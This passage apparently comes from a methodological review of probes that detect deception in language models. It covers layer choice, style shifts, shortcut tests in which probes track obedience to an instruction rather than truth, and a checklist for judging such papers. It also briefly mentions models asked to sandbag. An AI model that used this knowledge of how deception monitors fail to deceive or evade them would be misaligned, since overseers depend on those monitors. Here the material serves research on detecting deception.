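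Kumar concludes that the probes fail because different kinds of deception look different inside the model, and the layer check supports this. But the layer check's starting condition, which Kumar describes as the one that produced the main table, doesn't match that table. The layer check gives 0.711 and 0.602 for these two models, while recomputing the average of the main table's six scores across data sets gives 0.575 and 0.418. The two tables probably come from different runs. Transfer is poor in both, but a replicator would have to explain the mismatch before relying on a difference of 0.03.

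The layer mattered a great deal in another of Kumar's experiments. A probe on the largest model (27 billion parameters) scored almost perfectly on ordinary answers, but its average score fell to 0.485 when the model had to answer in a style such as slang or Shakespearean English. Kumar added answers in four styles to the training data and tested the new probe on four other styles.

| Probe on the largest model | Layer | Average AUROC on the four held-out styles |
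|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training data | 27 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary training data | 34 | 0.921 |
| Training data with four added styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the gain, 0.436 out of 0.498, came before Kumar added any styles to the training data, apparently from the move to layer 34. In the abstract, Kumar credits the more varied training data with fixing the collapse, and discloses the change of layer among the study's limitations. A team could not have used ordinary answers to choose between the layers, because the probe was almost perfect on them at both. A replicator using layer 27 would report a collapse and one using layer 34 a modest drop, without either making a mistake.

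Kumar also ran a check for confounds that needed no new data. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the right answer despite being told to lie. The probe did as well on these as on the real lies (0.999 against 0.998 on one model). It had probably learned to recognise the instruction, or perhaps an intention to deceive, rather than whether the answer was deceptive.

### Testing a suspected shortcut

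Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt three of Apollo's probes on the original 70-billion-parameter model. They had the model answer each yes/no question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could tell the two sets of answers apart from the system prompt (the standing instruction before the question) alone. To rule this out, they also placed both answers after the persona's prompt, so that only the answer differed.

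For a sharper test, they made truth conflict with the suspected shortcut, obedience to the instruction. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, comes in round brackets, while a wrong answer, 11, comes in square brackets. A probe that tracks truth should score 13 higher, and one that tracks obedience should score 11 higher.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | Bracket test |
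|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Apollo, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.170 is strong evidence that Apollo's instruction-based probe responds to whether an answer obeys the prompt, which would make sense because obedience and honesty go together in most data. The drop to 0.438 is harder to interpret. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, and they accept that role-play is not a clear case of deception. Natarajan and colleagues point out that AI companies would prefer probes that don't flag harmless role-play. A probe for the intention to deceive might be right not to flag the flat-earther role-play.

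Apollo's third probe compares the model's activations when it answers "Yes" and "No" to a question about its own deception. Apollo reversed the probe's expected direction because that worked better on its data. The reversed probe scored 0.196 on the persona answers, where the expected direction would have done better. This is the free choice of sign described in "How much picking the best setting inflates a result", and it shows that a result can reverse on new data because of a choice the team made after seeing results.

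The fourth probe's perfect score on the bracket test is weak evidence in its favour, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to break the link between truth and obedience. They say the score is no surprise. The persona results are more informative, because the probe stayed above 0.9 on all three models they tested. They expect that other shortcuts remain. On Gemma 4, one older probe passed all three of their shortcut tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers came after the persona's prompt.

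### Questions to put to any paper

- How many settings did the team try, including pilots? EleutherAI published the averages for 26 combinations on Mistral, so a reader can see that the best batch detector was 0.07 ahead of the next one listed. The same post mentions a few others that the team tried, such as two more batch scoring rules, without listing their averages. A paper that describes one detector gives no idea of how close the others came.
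- On what data did the team make each choice, and do any of the headline scores come from those data? For Apollo's probes, this separates the role-play score from the others.
- Who tuned the baselines, and how many tries did each one get? Von Klinski and colleagues gave two of Apollo's probes a more favourable rule for choosing the layer than their own probe had, and reported the results of the ordinary rule as well. Natarajan and colleagues ran 16 new probes per data set against one old one, which anyone quoting their gain should mention.
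- What did the team leave out, and did anybody know the detection scores at the time? EleutherAI dropped data sets on which a model had not become quirky, which it judged from the model's answers. Kumar dropped sandbagging because the models wouldn't underperform on request.
- Could something trivial predict the label, such as a name, the system prompt or the format of the answer? If so, the team should have tested cases in which it predicts the wrong label.
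- Did the team change one thing at a time between the result that failed and the one that worked?
- What can an outsider rescore? With the scores for each example, anyone can recompute the AUROC in minutes. Checking for tuning takes the frozen detector and instructions for collecting more test cases of the same kind.
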